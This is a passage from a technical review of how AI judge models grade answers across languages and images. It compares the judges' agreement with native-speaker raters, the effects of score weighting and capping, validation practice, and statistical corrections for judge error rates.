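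Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore also had native speakers rate real answers from three systems to 100 questions in each of four languages. Three people scored each answer. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the average human score.

| Judge | Bengali | Hindi | Telugu | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
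| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Hercule | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Hercule did best in three of the four languages, even though it is far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Agreement in Bengali was low for every judge. The human raters did not agree closely with one another either (the published agreement is 0.38 to 0.46), so their average scores are an imperfect standard. All the judges in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may do better without special training.

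Training in the answer language mattered a great deal. A Llama model of the same size trained only on English examples reached an average kappa of 0.50 on the test set, and 0.08 in Hindi. A version trained on Bengali averaged 0.71 across the six languages. An English reference did not help much if the judge had not been trained to grade in the answer language or a related one.

To test the reference itself, the researchers trained versions without one and, for French, a version with a French reference.

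| Reference | Kappa in French |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| French | 0.73 |
| English | 0.75 |

Having a reference mattered more than its language. Doddapaneni and colleagues describe the difference between French and English as not significant. They recommend English references because they are easier to obtain and take up less of the judge's input, especially compared with texts in scripts such as Telugu. Even with English references, about 20% of the Telugu examples were too long for Hercule.

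French is an easy test because it shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with English. Translation costs and the length limit kept the researchers from repeating the test in the other languages. The references were also originally in English, so the French ones were translations. For regional questions, the original reference is in the local language and the English one is the translation. If a developer translates the Slovak reference "Bryndzové halušky" as "potato dumplings with sheep's cheese", the judge might also accept "bryndzové pirohy", a different dish of filled dumplings with the same cheese, which the Slovak name would rule out.

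A judge given an English reference can still answer the question itself instead of using the reference. Hercule sometimes did this on difficult reasoning questions. Its answers were usually right in German and French but often wrong in low-resource languages.

### Giving the judge two references

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* gave the judge M-Prometheus 14B both a local-language reference and an English one. The English instructions were to accept a correct answer even if it was in another language or spelled a name differently.

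The five authors then checked a sample of the answers by hand, with one person rating each answer. They excluded answers that nobody could judge and those from one model that they later had to rerun. On the remaining 935, the judge agreed with the human verdict 80.3% of the time (kappa 0.60). The results differed greatly between the three datasets.

| Dataset | Agreement with human verdicts | Direction of the judge's errors |
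|---|---|---|
| Questions about particular countries and cultures | 81.6% | Accepted 5.7 points too few |
| General trivia | 89.8% | Accepted 7.7 points too few |
| Multiple-choice exam questions with a short explanation | 69.3% | Accepted 28.1 points too many |

On the cultural questions, the judge's strictness also varied with the language requested for the answer. It accepted the same share of answers as the human raters in English and Korean, but a share 11.3 percentage points lower in Chinese and 14.0 points lower in Hindi. With only about 50 answers in each language, the Hindi difference is about seven answers. Some of it may come from the scoring program, which counted unreadable or undecided verdicts as rejections, since these verdicts were most common in Hindi.

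Mixing languages seems to have made grading harder. On the two sets of free-text questions, the judge and the human raters agreed on 91.5% of answers when the question and requested answer were in the same language, and on 84.5% when they were in different languages. Across all three datasets, agreement was 81.5% when the system replied in the requested language and 70.2% when its reply mixed languages.

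The exam questions show how much an unchecked judge can distort a comparison between languages. The judge accepted 66.0% of the answers in the sample, including 55 that gave the wrong option, while the human raters accepted 37.9%. When the researchers compared the chosen letter with the correct one for all the answers, systems were 19.8 percentage points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones. Faulty translations of the Hindi questions account for part of that gap. With the judge's verdicts, the gap was only 3.8 points, because the judge accepted too many wrong answers. A developer does not need a judge for questions like these, since a simple program can compare the letters.

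The study did not test the same judge with only one of the references, so it cannot show whether the second one helped. Its results do indicate that a judge can grade inaccurately even when it has two references.

### Which set-up suits which judge

The following choices have the most support, though some of them rest on a single study.

| Judge | Best-supported instruction language | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
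| Small judges trained from Llama 3.1 | English, in training and in use | Closer to the intended scores in Spanish and Basque |
| Aya Expanse 32B | English | Closer to human ratings of translations |
| Gemma 3 27B | The answer language, by a small margin | Closer to human ratings of translations |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B | Either | Little difference in agreement with people |
| GPT-5 mini | English | More stable scores for Korean answers, with accuracy untested |

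For any other judge, English instructions are a reasonable starting point because they are easier to write and check and avoid translation errors. The prompt should specify the answer's language and define the highest score. A developer who can call on speakers of the language can also test translated instructions on a sample of human-graded answers, and should repeat the test after changing the judge. None of these studies compared instruction languages for a current flagship model.

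The reference should probably stay in its original language. For a question from an English dataset, that means English, and translating the reference into French did not help. For a question about a Slovak dish or a Czech castle, it means Slovak or Czech, perhaps with an English version added. Translating the candidate answer has the least support of the four options, at least when the judge does the translating.

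All these tests used only text, and an image can add another language to the prompt. For the photograph of the metro sign reading "Університет", a judge can compare the sign directly with a Ukrainian reference. With the English reference "University", it has to translate the sign and then compare it with an answer that may be in either language. A local-language reference may therefore be more useful when the judge also sees the image, but no one seems to have tested this.

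## Whether a weighted score keeps correctness apart from detail, coherence and fluency

A developer can give correctness a large weight to try to stop polished wrong answers from outranking plain right ones. This works only if the judge scores correctness accurately. To compare totals between languages, style scores must also mean the same thing in each language.

### A fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one

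Suppose two systems answer the castle question. The first names the wrong king in good Czech. The second replies "Karel IV. nechat postavit" (roughly "Charles IV to have built"), which names the right king but leaves the verb in the infinitive. The scores below are invented, and the weights are 0.5 for correctness, 0.2 each for coherence and detail, and 0.1 for fluency.

| Candidate answer | Correctness | Coherence | Detail | Fluency | Weighted score |
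|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-king answer | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Clumsy right answer | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |

With these weights, the right answer scores higher. Equal weights reverse the order, giving 4.0 to the answer with the wrong king and 3.0 to the right one. Under the original weights, the order also reverses, at 4.0 to 3.7, if the judge gives the wrong-king answer 3 for correctness, perhaps because Přemysl Otakar II was at least a king of Bohemia. The two answers would tie if that correctness score were 2.4, so the order holds if the judge is one point too generous but reverses if it is two points too generous.

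A heavier weight leaves more room for error. On a scale from 1 to 5, each of the other qualities can favour the wrong answer by at most 4 points. If w is the weight of correctness and d is the gap between the two correctness scores, the right answer is certain to win only if

w × d > (1 − w) × 4, which means w > 4 / (4 + d)

When the judge scores correctness perfectly, d is 4 and w must be more than 0.5. If it scores the wrong answer 3 for correctness, d is 2 and w must be more than 0.67. If it scores the wrong answer 4, d is 1 and w must be more than 0.8, so the other qualities hardly count.

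Totals are also hard to compare between languages. Suppose a judge marks coherence and fluency one point lower in Czech than in English, while the facts are equally good. The average total falls by 0.3. It would fall by the same amount if 15 in every 100 answers went from completely right to completely wrong, because each would lose 2 points. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell whether the drop comes from clumsy Czech or wrong facts.

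### Capping the score of a wrong answer

Another approach is to cap the total score when an answer fails on correctness. The table applies two versions of this rule to the same example, with the original weights.

| Rule | Wrong king, correctness scored 1 | Wrong king, correctness scored 3 | Clumsy right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Total at most 2 if correctness is below 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
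| Total at most 2 if correctness is below 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

A cap makes up for badly chosen weights. Even with equal weights, the wrong-king answer would get 2.0 and the right answer 3.0. The first cap, though, has no effect if the judge gives the wrong answer 3 for correctness. The second cap still limits the score in that case, but it also limits the scores of partly right answers that deserve a 3.

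Caps also magnify small changes in the judge's scores. Under the first cap, an answer that scores 5 on everything but correctness drops from 4.0 to 2.0 if its correctness score falls from 3 to 2 on a second run. Without the cap, it would drop only to 3.5. Grading criteria that award points only for content, like those in *KOFFVQA*, avoid both problems.

### Poor answers that score near the middle

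Judge models often give a bad answer a score of 3 instead of 1. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models with human raters on 5,717 answers from Chen and colleagues' mainly English benchmark. The judges saw the image but no reference answer, and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 5 covering relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, creativity and level of detail. The table shows each judge's average score for answers at each human score, calculated from the published errors.

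| Human score | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

Phi-4's averages for the worst and best answers are less than one point apart. If a judge scored correctness this way and correctness had a weight of 0.5, the total scores of a right and a wrong answer would differ by about half a point because of correctness, instead of two points. Correctness would then have far less influence on the total than its assigned weight suggests.

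The table probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. A judge can't score below 1, so any error on the worst answers raises their average score. Only one person rated each answer, and that person's mistakes also make the judges look less accurate at both ends of the scale.

Kumar and colleagues then measured how precisely a judge's score predicts a human's. They used conformal prediction, which turns a single score into a range.

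1. They recorded the probability that the judge assigned to each score from 1 to 5, as well as the score it gave.
2. On half of the answers, they trained a small model to predict the human score from those probabilities, and worked out how wide the ranges had to be to contain the human score 90% of the time.
3. They applied the result to the other half, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random splits.

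The ranges averaged 2.85 points wide for Gemini, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic and 3.13 for Phi-4, out of a possible 4. When the researchers rounded the ends to whole scores, more than two-thirds of the ranges covered the entire scale from 1 to 5.

Even these widths make the judges look better than they are. People gave 88.8% of the answers a score of 2 or more, so a fixed range from 2 to 5, three points wide, would contain nearly 90% of the human scores without a judge. Gemini's ranges were only slightly narrower than three points.

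Kumar and colleagues conclude that judges can rank answers correctly but can't score them. Their clearest example is a set of chart questions, where LLaVA-Critic had its highest correlation with human judgments (0.507) but its ranges were 3.08 points wide. That correlation is moderate, and across all the answers the three judges reached only 0.30 to 0.46, so they didn't rank the answers well either.

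On a separate set of 8,726 image captions, LLaVA-Critic's ranges were only 0.68 points wide, and its scores had a correlation of 0.906 with people's ratings. Several people had rated each caption, and captions are all one kind of task, so the researchers take this result as evidence that the task and the quality of the human ratings matter more than the judge. But Phi-4's correlation on the same captions was only 0.128, so the choice of judge matters too.

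The 90% guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble those used to set the ranges. A developer who set the ranges on English answers could not rely on them for Czech ones.

### Scoring each quality with its own prompt

When a judge model scores every quality in one reply, good writing may raise the correctness score. Asking about each quality separately might prevent this. *Multi-modal, Multi-task, Multi-criteria Automatic Evaluation with Vision Language Models* (Oi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) introduces HarmonicEval, in which GPT-4o scores an answer five times, once each for correctness, completeness, clarity, fluency and conciseness. GPT-4o sees the image but no reference answer, and the test material is in English.

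HarmonicEval sets the weights by how sure the judge is of each score. For each quality, it averages the five possible scores by the probability that the judge assigns to them, and calculates their standard deviation, σ. A small σ means that nearly all the probability is on one score. The weight is then proportional to

σ^(−2(1 − γ)/γ)

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all the weights are equal, and as γ approaches 0 only the score with the smallest σ counts. Oi and colleagues chose 0.75.

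These weights reflect the judge's confidence, not how much each quality matters to the developer. Suppose σ is 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for fluency, because the judge has high confidence that an answer reads well but low confidence about who built the castle. At γ = 0.75, fluency would get about 2.5 times the weight of correctness. A fluent wrong answer is most dangerous when the question is hard to check, and HarmonicEval would give correctness less weight in those cases.

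To test the method, three people scored each of 1,200 answers on the five qualities, and people also chose the best of three answers to each question. HarmonicEval matched their choices 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a simple average of the same five scores and 72.0% for a single overall score from a prompt that listed all five qualities. With 100 images for each of four tasks, differences this small could be chance. When γ was 0.01, so that the judge's confidence alone decided which score counted, HarmonicEval's agreement with people fell to 57.7%.

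Comparing the judge's separate correctness score with the human scores for correctness is more useful. The table shows Kendall's tau for HarmonicEval and for GPT-FLEUR, which has GPT-4o give one overall score.

| Task | Correctness, separate score | Correctness, overall score | Fluency, separate score | Fluency, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an object in a picture | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
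| Answering a question about a picture | 0.535 | 0.547 | 0.519 | 0.350 |
| Answering a question about a document | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.372 |
| Describing a picture | 0.447 | 0.475 | 0.364 | 0.291 |

Asking about correctness separately did little or nothing to bring the judge's correctness scores closer to people's. Separate questions helped much more with fluency. Separate scores let a developer see why an answer lost points, but a judge that misreads the image will give the wrong correctness score under either method. The judge may also let its preference for more informative answers affect that score.

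An error on one quality can also distort the total. When the small model LLaVA-1.5 7B was the judge, separate scores matched people's choices slightly less often than an overall score did (67.4% against 68.6%), because the model's conciseness scores were too low. A judge that scores fluency too low in Czech or Estonian could cause the same problem.

Human raters gave most of these English answers a 5 for fluency, even when the system had misunderstood the image. Fluency therefore adds nearly the same amount to every English total and has little effect on the ranking. In smaller languages, where systems write less well, fluency can affect the ranking much more.

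### Fluency and coherence in three related languages

*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) tested whether a judge scores such qualities the same way in three Finno-Ugric languages, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Six systems wrote customer-support dialogues in each language from the same templates, which set details such as the industry, the customer's problem and the number of messages. GPT-5 mini then scored 100 dialogues per system in each language from the text alone, with English instructions and no reference answer.

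They argue that if the judge works equally well in all three languages, it should rank the six systems in about the same order in each. The table gives their published Kendall's tau for each pair of languages.

| Quality | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Readability | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
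| Coherence | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that developers can trust a judge's rankings for grammar, readability and fluency across these languages, but not for coherence. Their average scores do not support the conclusion about coherence. The next table shows two qualities, each scored from 0 to 3.

| System | Coherence: Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian | Fluency: Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
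|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.29 | 2.45 | 2.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 1.17 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 1.81 | 1.75 |

The coherence rankings are almost the same in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two systems change places, usually over a few hundredths of a point. Tau calculated from these averages would be between 0.80 and 0.87. The main text also gives different values from the table of correlations, such as −0.17 instead of 0.28 for Finnish and Hungarian. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the study is weak evidence that judges score coherence inconsistently.

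The study found stable rankings for fluency, but the scores varied widely. The six systems averaged 1.64 for fluency in Estonian, 2.00 in both Finnish and Hungarian, and 2.97 in English. Coherence varied much less, from 2.75 in Estonian to 2.95 in English. In a weighted total, a system would therefore lose points in Estonian mainly for poor fluency.

Some of that loss is surely deserved. The dialogues were new in each language rather than translated, and the systems may write worse Estonian. Three native speakers who read 100 of the Estonian dialogues found them mostly logical but unnatural. But they gave an average fluency score of 2.11, about half a point above the judge's. The judge may have been too harsh, or the 100 dialogues they read may have included more from the better systems.

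Chung and Freienthal also had a native speaker translate the judge's instructions into Estonian. They report that scores moved by less than 0.05, but the published coherence averages fell from 2.34 to 2.24 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.56 to 2.45 for Command-R. These changes are still small, and the six systems kept the same order for coherence, so the instruction language made little difference to GPT-5 mini's average scores in Estonian.

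### One number for accuracy and language

In *VLURes*, the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, sees the image and its accompanying article but gives each answer a single score for content and language together. The benchmark reports the average of these scores as "accuracy", so an accuracy of 79% does not necessarily mean that 79% of a system's answers were right.

When GPT-4o described the same pictures, with the same accompanying articles, in four languages, it scored 85.1 in English, 83.9 in Swahili, 79.0 in Japanese and 78.5 in Urdu. We can't tell from the score whether GPT-4o described the pictures less accurately in Urdu, or less elegantly, or whether the judge marked good Urdu too low. *VLURes* uses the variation between languages to measure how robust a system is, so if the judge is harsher on one language, that counts as a weakness of the system.

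The lowest scores are even harder to interpret. Qwen2-VL 7B scores 0.0 for recognising objects in Swahili and Urdu in most conditions, but 60.5 in both languages when it had one worked example and had to give reasons. *VLURes* describes the model's replies in these languages as unintelligible in one place, and mentions missing Swahili results for several systems elsewhere. We can't tell from either explanation whether the model recognised the objects.

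Human answers in English scored 81.9 on questions about the picture and article, while GPT-4o's scored 90.8. *VLURes* suggests that the people were tired or made mistakes. But the score also covers helpfulness and linguistic quality, so correct answers may have lost points for being short.

Two native speakers of each language also scored the systems' answers out of 100, independently of each other. This is a better check than many benchmarks make, but the main results do not include a figure for how closely the judge agreed with them. Even close agreement on the total would not show that the judge and the speakers had taken points off for the same reasons.

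### Who can judge fluency in a smaller language

Judges may be worse at recognising good writing than their fluent explanations suggest. In *Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework*, Statkiewicz, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language models for Polish and compared their image descriptions with those of other models. They asked separately which description was in better Polish and which matched the picture better. The instructions were in Polish, and no reference answer was given.

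They used Llama 3.3 70B as a text-only judge of language and told it to ignore meaning. In one example from its prompt, the judge should choose between two sentences about a green elephant playing the violin under water by picking the one that puts "violin" in the right grammatical case. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which saw the image, judged content. Native Polish linguists then compared some of the same descriptions without knowing which model had written them. The table shows how often the linguists and each judge model preferred LLaVA-PLLuM, the best of the new models, to Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral.

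| Who compared the descriptions | Ties allowed | Better Polish | Better content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 48% | Not asked |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | No | Not asked | 49% |
| Polish linguists | Yes | 84% | 39%, against 34% for Pixtral |

The linguists strongly preferred LLaVA-PLLuM's Polish, while the judge's results showed almost no difference. The rule on ties can't explain this, because forcing the linguists to choose could only have raised their 84%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though the linguists compared only 122 pairs of descriptions from these two models.

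A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also disagreed with the linguists. It could declare a tie, yet it rated the Polish of LLaVA-Bielik, another of the new models, as good as or better than Qwen2.5-VL's in only 48.1% of pairs. The linguists preferred the new models' Polish in at least 64% of pairs in every comparison.

The judge and the linguists were much closer on content. Excluding ties, the linguists chose LLaVA-PLLuM about 53% of the time and the judge 49%. Statkiewicz and colleagues had meant to assess content separately, but their prompt for the content judge also listed correct language and conciseness among the things to consider, so this agreement may not reflect content alone.

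Only one linguist compared each pair, so we can't tell from the study how often linguists would disagree with one another. The three native Estonian speakers who read the support dialogues often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.321 for fluency and 0.385 for coherence. One dialogue got 1 out of 3 for fluency partly because the agent introduced himself as "Harald siin" ("Harald here"), which sounds like a translation from English. A rater noted that an Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald"). The phrase is grammatical, so a judge that checks for errors would pass it, and native speakers may differ on how much it matters.

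Judges missed differences in Polish that were obvious to linguists, even though Polish has far more text available for training than Estonian or Swahili. In a smaller language, a developer has even less reason to let a judge's fluency score affect the total. The developer can publish correctness separately and ask a few native speakers to rate the writing in a sample of answers, using shared examples to agree on how serious a phrase like "Harald siin" is.

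## How the judge's grades are checked against human raters

Linguists compared some of the same descriptions as the judges, and only that comparison showed Statkiewicz and colleagues that their judges had missed differences in Polish. A developer needs a check like this in every language.

### How many studies make the check

The 2026 review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research, as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned model judges, 33 used one to grade texts in multilingual or low-resource settings. The table shows how those 33 papers tested their judges, with counts based on the review's entry for each paper.

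| Test of the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or existing labels, in every language used | 15 |
| Against people or existing labels, in some of the languages | 3 |
| Against people or existing labels, in English only | 2 |
| Against people or existing labels, languages not stated | 3 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| None | 8 |

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or existing labels, and 15 of those 23 covered all their languages. The review's own table therefore does not support its conclusion that researchers still validate judges mostly in English alone. The count of 15 may be slightly high, because it includes two papers that used only one language and the paper by Doddapaneni and colleagues, who collected human ratings in four of Hercule's six languages.

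The eight papers that didn't check their judge against human raters are a bigger concern. Three of them graded texts in low-resource languages, and one of these three used GPT-4o's preferences as the correct answers in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba. Another of the eight translated an English test into Arabic and relied on the judge's agreement of about 85% with human raters in English. One of the two papers that checked only in English, where a check was least needed, built its judge for conversations in five languages.

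The review recommends validating the judge in each language, having people rate at least a sample of the answers, and reporting statistical uncertainty. It also recommends testing whether a simpler measure, such as shared character sequences, works as well as the judge. Knowledge of a culture should be treated as separate from knowledge of its language. The review's checklist for researchers includes trying more than one judge and describing the raters' language skills and expertise. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family.

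### The steps of a sound check

1. In each language, draw a random sample from the answers that the judge accepted and another from those it rejected.
2. Give every sampled answer to at least two native speakers who know the subject and can see the image. Do not show them the judge's verdicts.
3. Have them rate the answers independently, and calculate how well they agree before they discuss any differences.
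4. Compare the judge's verdicts with theirs on the same answers.
5. Report how many right answers the judge rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted, for each language and each criterion.

When one verdict is rare, sampling accepted and rejected answers separately ensures that people rate enough of both. The results must then be weighted to match the full set of answers. For example, if a judge accepts 150 of 1,000 Czech answers and people rate 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones, each accepted answer in the sample represents 1.5 answers and each rejected one represents 8.5.

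| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 150 | 850 |
| Answers that people rated | 100 | 100 |
| Right answers among those | 90 | 5 |
| Estimated right answers among all | 135 | 42.5 |

The judge accepted 135 of about 178 right answers, or 76%. Without scaling up the counts, the rate would be 90 out of 95, or 95%, which would hide the judge's main fault of rejecting right answers.

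Other ways of choosing answers can make the judge look better than it is. For *LuxInstruct* (2025), a set of training examples in Luxembourgish, people checked only pairs of texts where three judges had all preferred the same text. The researchers also left out any pair that people called a tie. The remaining pairs were probably the easiest to judge, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how well the judges would match people on pairs where the judges disagreed.

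Measuring agreement separately for each verdict can also show which grades to trust. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared text judges with human experts in several languages. When a judge marked an output correct, the experts nearly always agreed, but when it marked one incorrect, they often considered it at least acceptable. With those results, a developer could accept the "correct" verdicts and have people review the "incorrect" ones. Agreement was unexpectedly low in English, where the judges tended to be stricter than the experts, so judges don't always agree best with people in English.

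### How well people agree with one another

A kappa of 0.6 between judge and raters is poor if two people reach 0.9 on the same answers, but good if they reach only 0.6. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both judge-rater and rater-rater agreement for an image-based test. In this benchmark, AI agents create and revise charts, and a judge that sees the finished chart grades it on 210 of the 260 tasks. The published prompts, tasks and criteria are in English, so the results may not hold in other languages.

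| Agreement with human raters | Another human rater | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on single criteria | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.778 |
| Agreement on task scores | 0.932 | 0.850 | 0.799 |
| Kendall's tau on the ranking of systems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The figure for task scores is an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's, falls if one rater consistently scores higher than another. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of five judges. One minus the weighted kappa is the disagreement between raters as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. This was about 10% between two people and 18% between Gemini and people, nearly twice as much.

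This close agreement depended on careful preparation. Experts spent about six hours on each set of grading criteria. Many criteria are yes-or-no checks of exact facts, such as whether one bubble in a chart represents 86 smokers aged 18 to 29. For some tasks, the judge also received the chart's data as text, so it did not have to read every number from the picture.

Meng and colleagues also pooled more than 3,000 criteria from four kinds of task into one kappa, which can raise the figure. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.59 on the pooled scores for all qualities, higher than the average for the separate qualities. If all raters give high marks for fluency and low marks for detail, their pooled scores will seem to agree even if they rank the answers differently on both qualities.

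Separate figures for each grading criterion can reveal large differences in how well a judge agrees with human raters. In one study covered by the review, DeepSeek-V3 graded summaries of court decisions in German, French and Italian. Its scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.27 to 0.30 for concrete matters, such as whether the summary cited the right articles of law, but at only 0.07 for qualities such as clarity and coherence.

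Agreement between people must also be measured in the same way as agreement with the judge. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use images and software tools, three people graded the same 100 attempts and had an average kappa of 0.782 with one another. The researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of the three and chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet because its agreement with that verdict came closest to 0.782. But a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's, so it is easier for a judge to match. Comparing the judge with each person separately would be fairer.

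### Why one overall figure misleads

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system answers 60% of the questions correctly in each of two languages, but the judge makes different errors in each language.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 5% | 20% |
| Score that the judge reports | 59% | 62% |
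| Judge's accuracy | 95% | 86% |

The system appears to do better in language B, where the judge is less accurate. In B the judge wrongly rejects 6 answers in 100 and wrongly accepts 8, so the reported score is too high. With equal numbers of answers in the two languages, the judge's overall accuracy is 90.5%, and the overall score it gives the system, 60.5%, is very close to the true score. A developer who saw only these overall figures would not know that the comparison between the languages is wrong.

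The differences between languages can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues tested a scoring model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, with the same pass mark for all languages. It accepted 23% of responses to safety questions in English and 67% of the same responses in Ukrainian.

A loose definition of agreement can also hide errors. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), one person and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as a text judge, scored the same 1,238 answers. On one criterion, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. But the scale appears to run only from 0 to 2, so a judge that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point. The person's average score was 0.054 and the judge's was 0.574. The weighted kappa was 0.112, although kappa tends to be low when nearly all the human scores are the same. There was only one human rater, so we can't tell from the study whether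 that person was unusually strict.

*MM-ToolSandBox* reports a similar result. A second judge checked whether a simulated user had behaved properly, and it agreed with a person on 77 of 100 attempts (kappa 0.142). The person passed 90 of the 100, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90. The published figures imply that the judge caught 4 of the 10 failures and wrongly failed 17 of the other 90 attempts.

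### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, the true share of right answers can be calculated from the reported one. Let r be the share of all answers that the judge accepts, a the share of right answers it accepts, b the share of wrong answers it accepts, and t the true share of right answers. The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so

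r = a × t + b × (1 − t), which gives t = (r − b) / (a − b)

The correction gives (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.60 for language A and (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60 for language B, which removes the false difference between them.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a margin of error that covers both the judge's grades and the human ratings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if a is greater than b, that is, if the judge does better than guessing.

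*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. This correction is valid only if the rates are the same throughout the larger set.

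The formula would change the results in *CUS-QA* considerably. On Ukrainian picture questions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 76% of the answers that Libovický and colleagues' raters accepted and about 2% of those they rejected. If it made errors at the same rates when grading GPT-5, the formula would raise GPT-5's reported accuracy from 37.2% to about 47%. However, those rates come from grading five much weaker systems and may not hold for GPT-5.

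### When the correction makes things worse

Error rates from one language can be wrong for another. Using language A's rates to correct the score for language B gives (0.62 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 63.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 62%. Averaging the rates over both languages also widens the false gap from 3 points to almost 4. A developer who has human ratings only in English should not use them to correct Czech scores.

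Error rates can also differ between systems in the same language. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two small models' answers to biology exam questions. The difference between a and b was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, which is hardly better than guessing. Applying one set of error rates to both models could make the corrected comparison favour the wrong model while appearing statistically certain. The formula divides by a − b, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the rates.

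That difference, a − b, is called Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using J to choose a judge, because ordinary accuracy depends on the share of answers that are right. J is 0.90 in language A and 0.70 in language B. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order.

### How many answers people need to rate

Suppose people check 275 answers, the number of questions in *KOFFVQA*, and find that the judge graded 95% of them correctly. The usual 95% margin of error is

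1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 275) = 0.026

The judge's true accuracy is probably between about 92.4% and 97.6%. With 50 answers the margin of error would be 6 points, and with 1,000 it would be 1.4. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. When two languages are compared using 275 answers each, the margin for the difference is about 3.6 points, so a check of that size could easily miss a 3-point loss of accuracy in Czech.

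Separate error rates for right and wrong answers are even less certain, because each uses only part of the sample. If 41 of the 275 answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those, the margin of error on that 90% is about 9 percentage points. This is another reason to sample by verdict when right answers are rare. Even a judge that makes no errors on 50 answers could still have an error rate of about 6%.

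These calculations treat the answers as independent. If ten systems answer the same 50 questions, the 500 answers contain less information than 500 answers to different questions, especially if the judge tends to misgrade the same questions whichever system answered, as Llama did in *CUS-QA*. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole questions when they estimate the margin, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does with whole papers.

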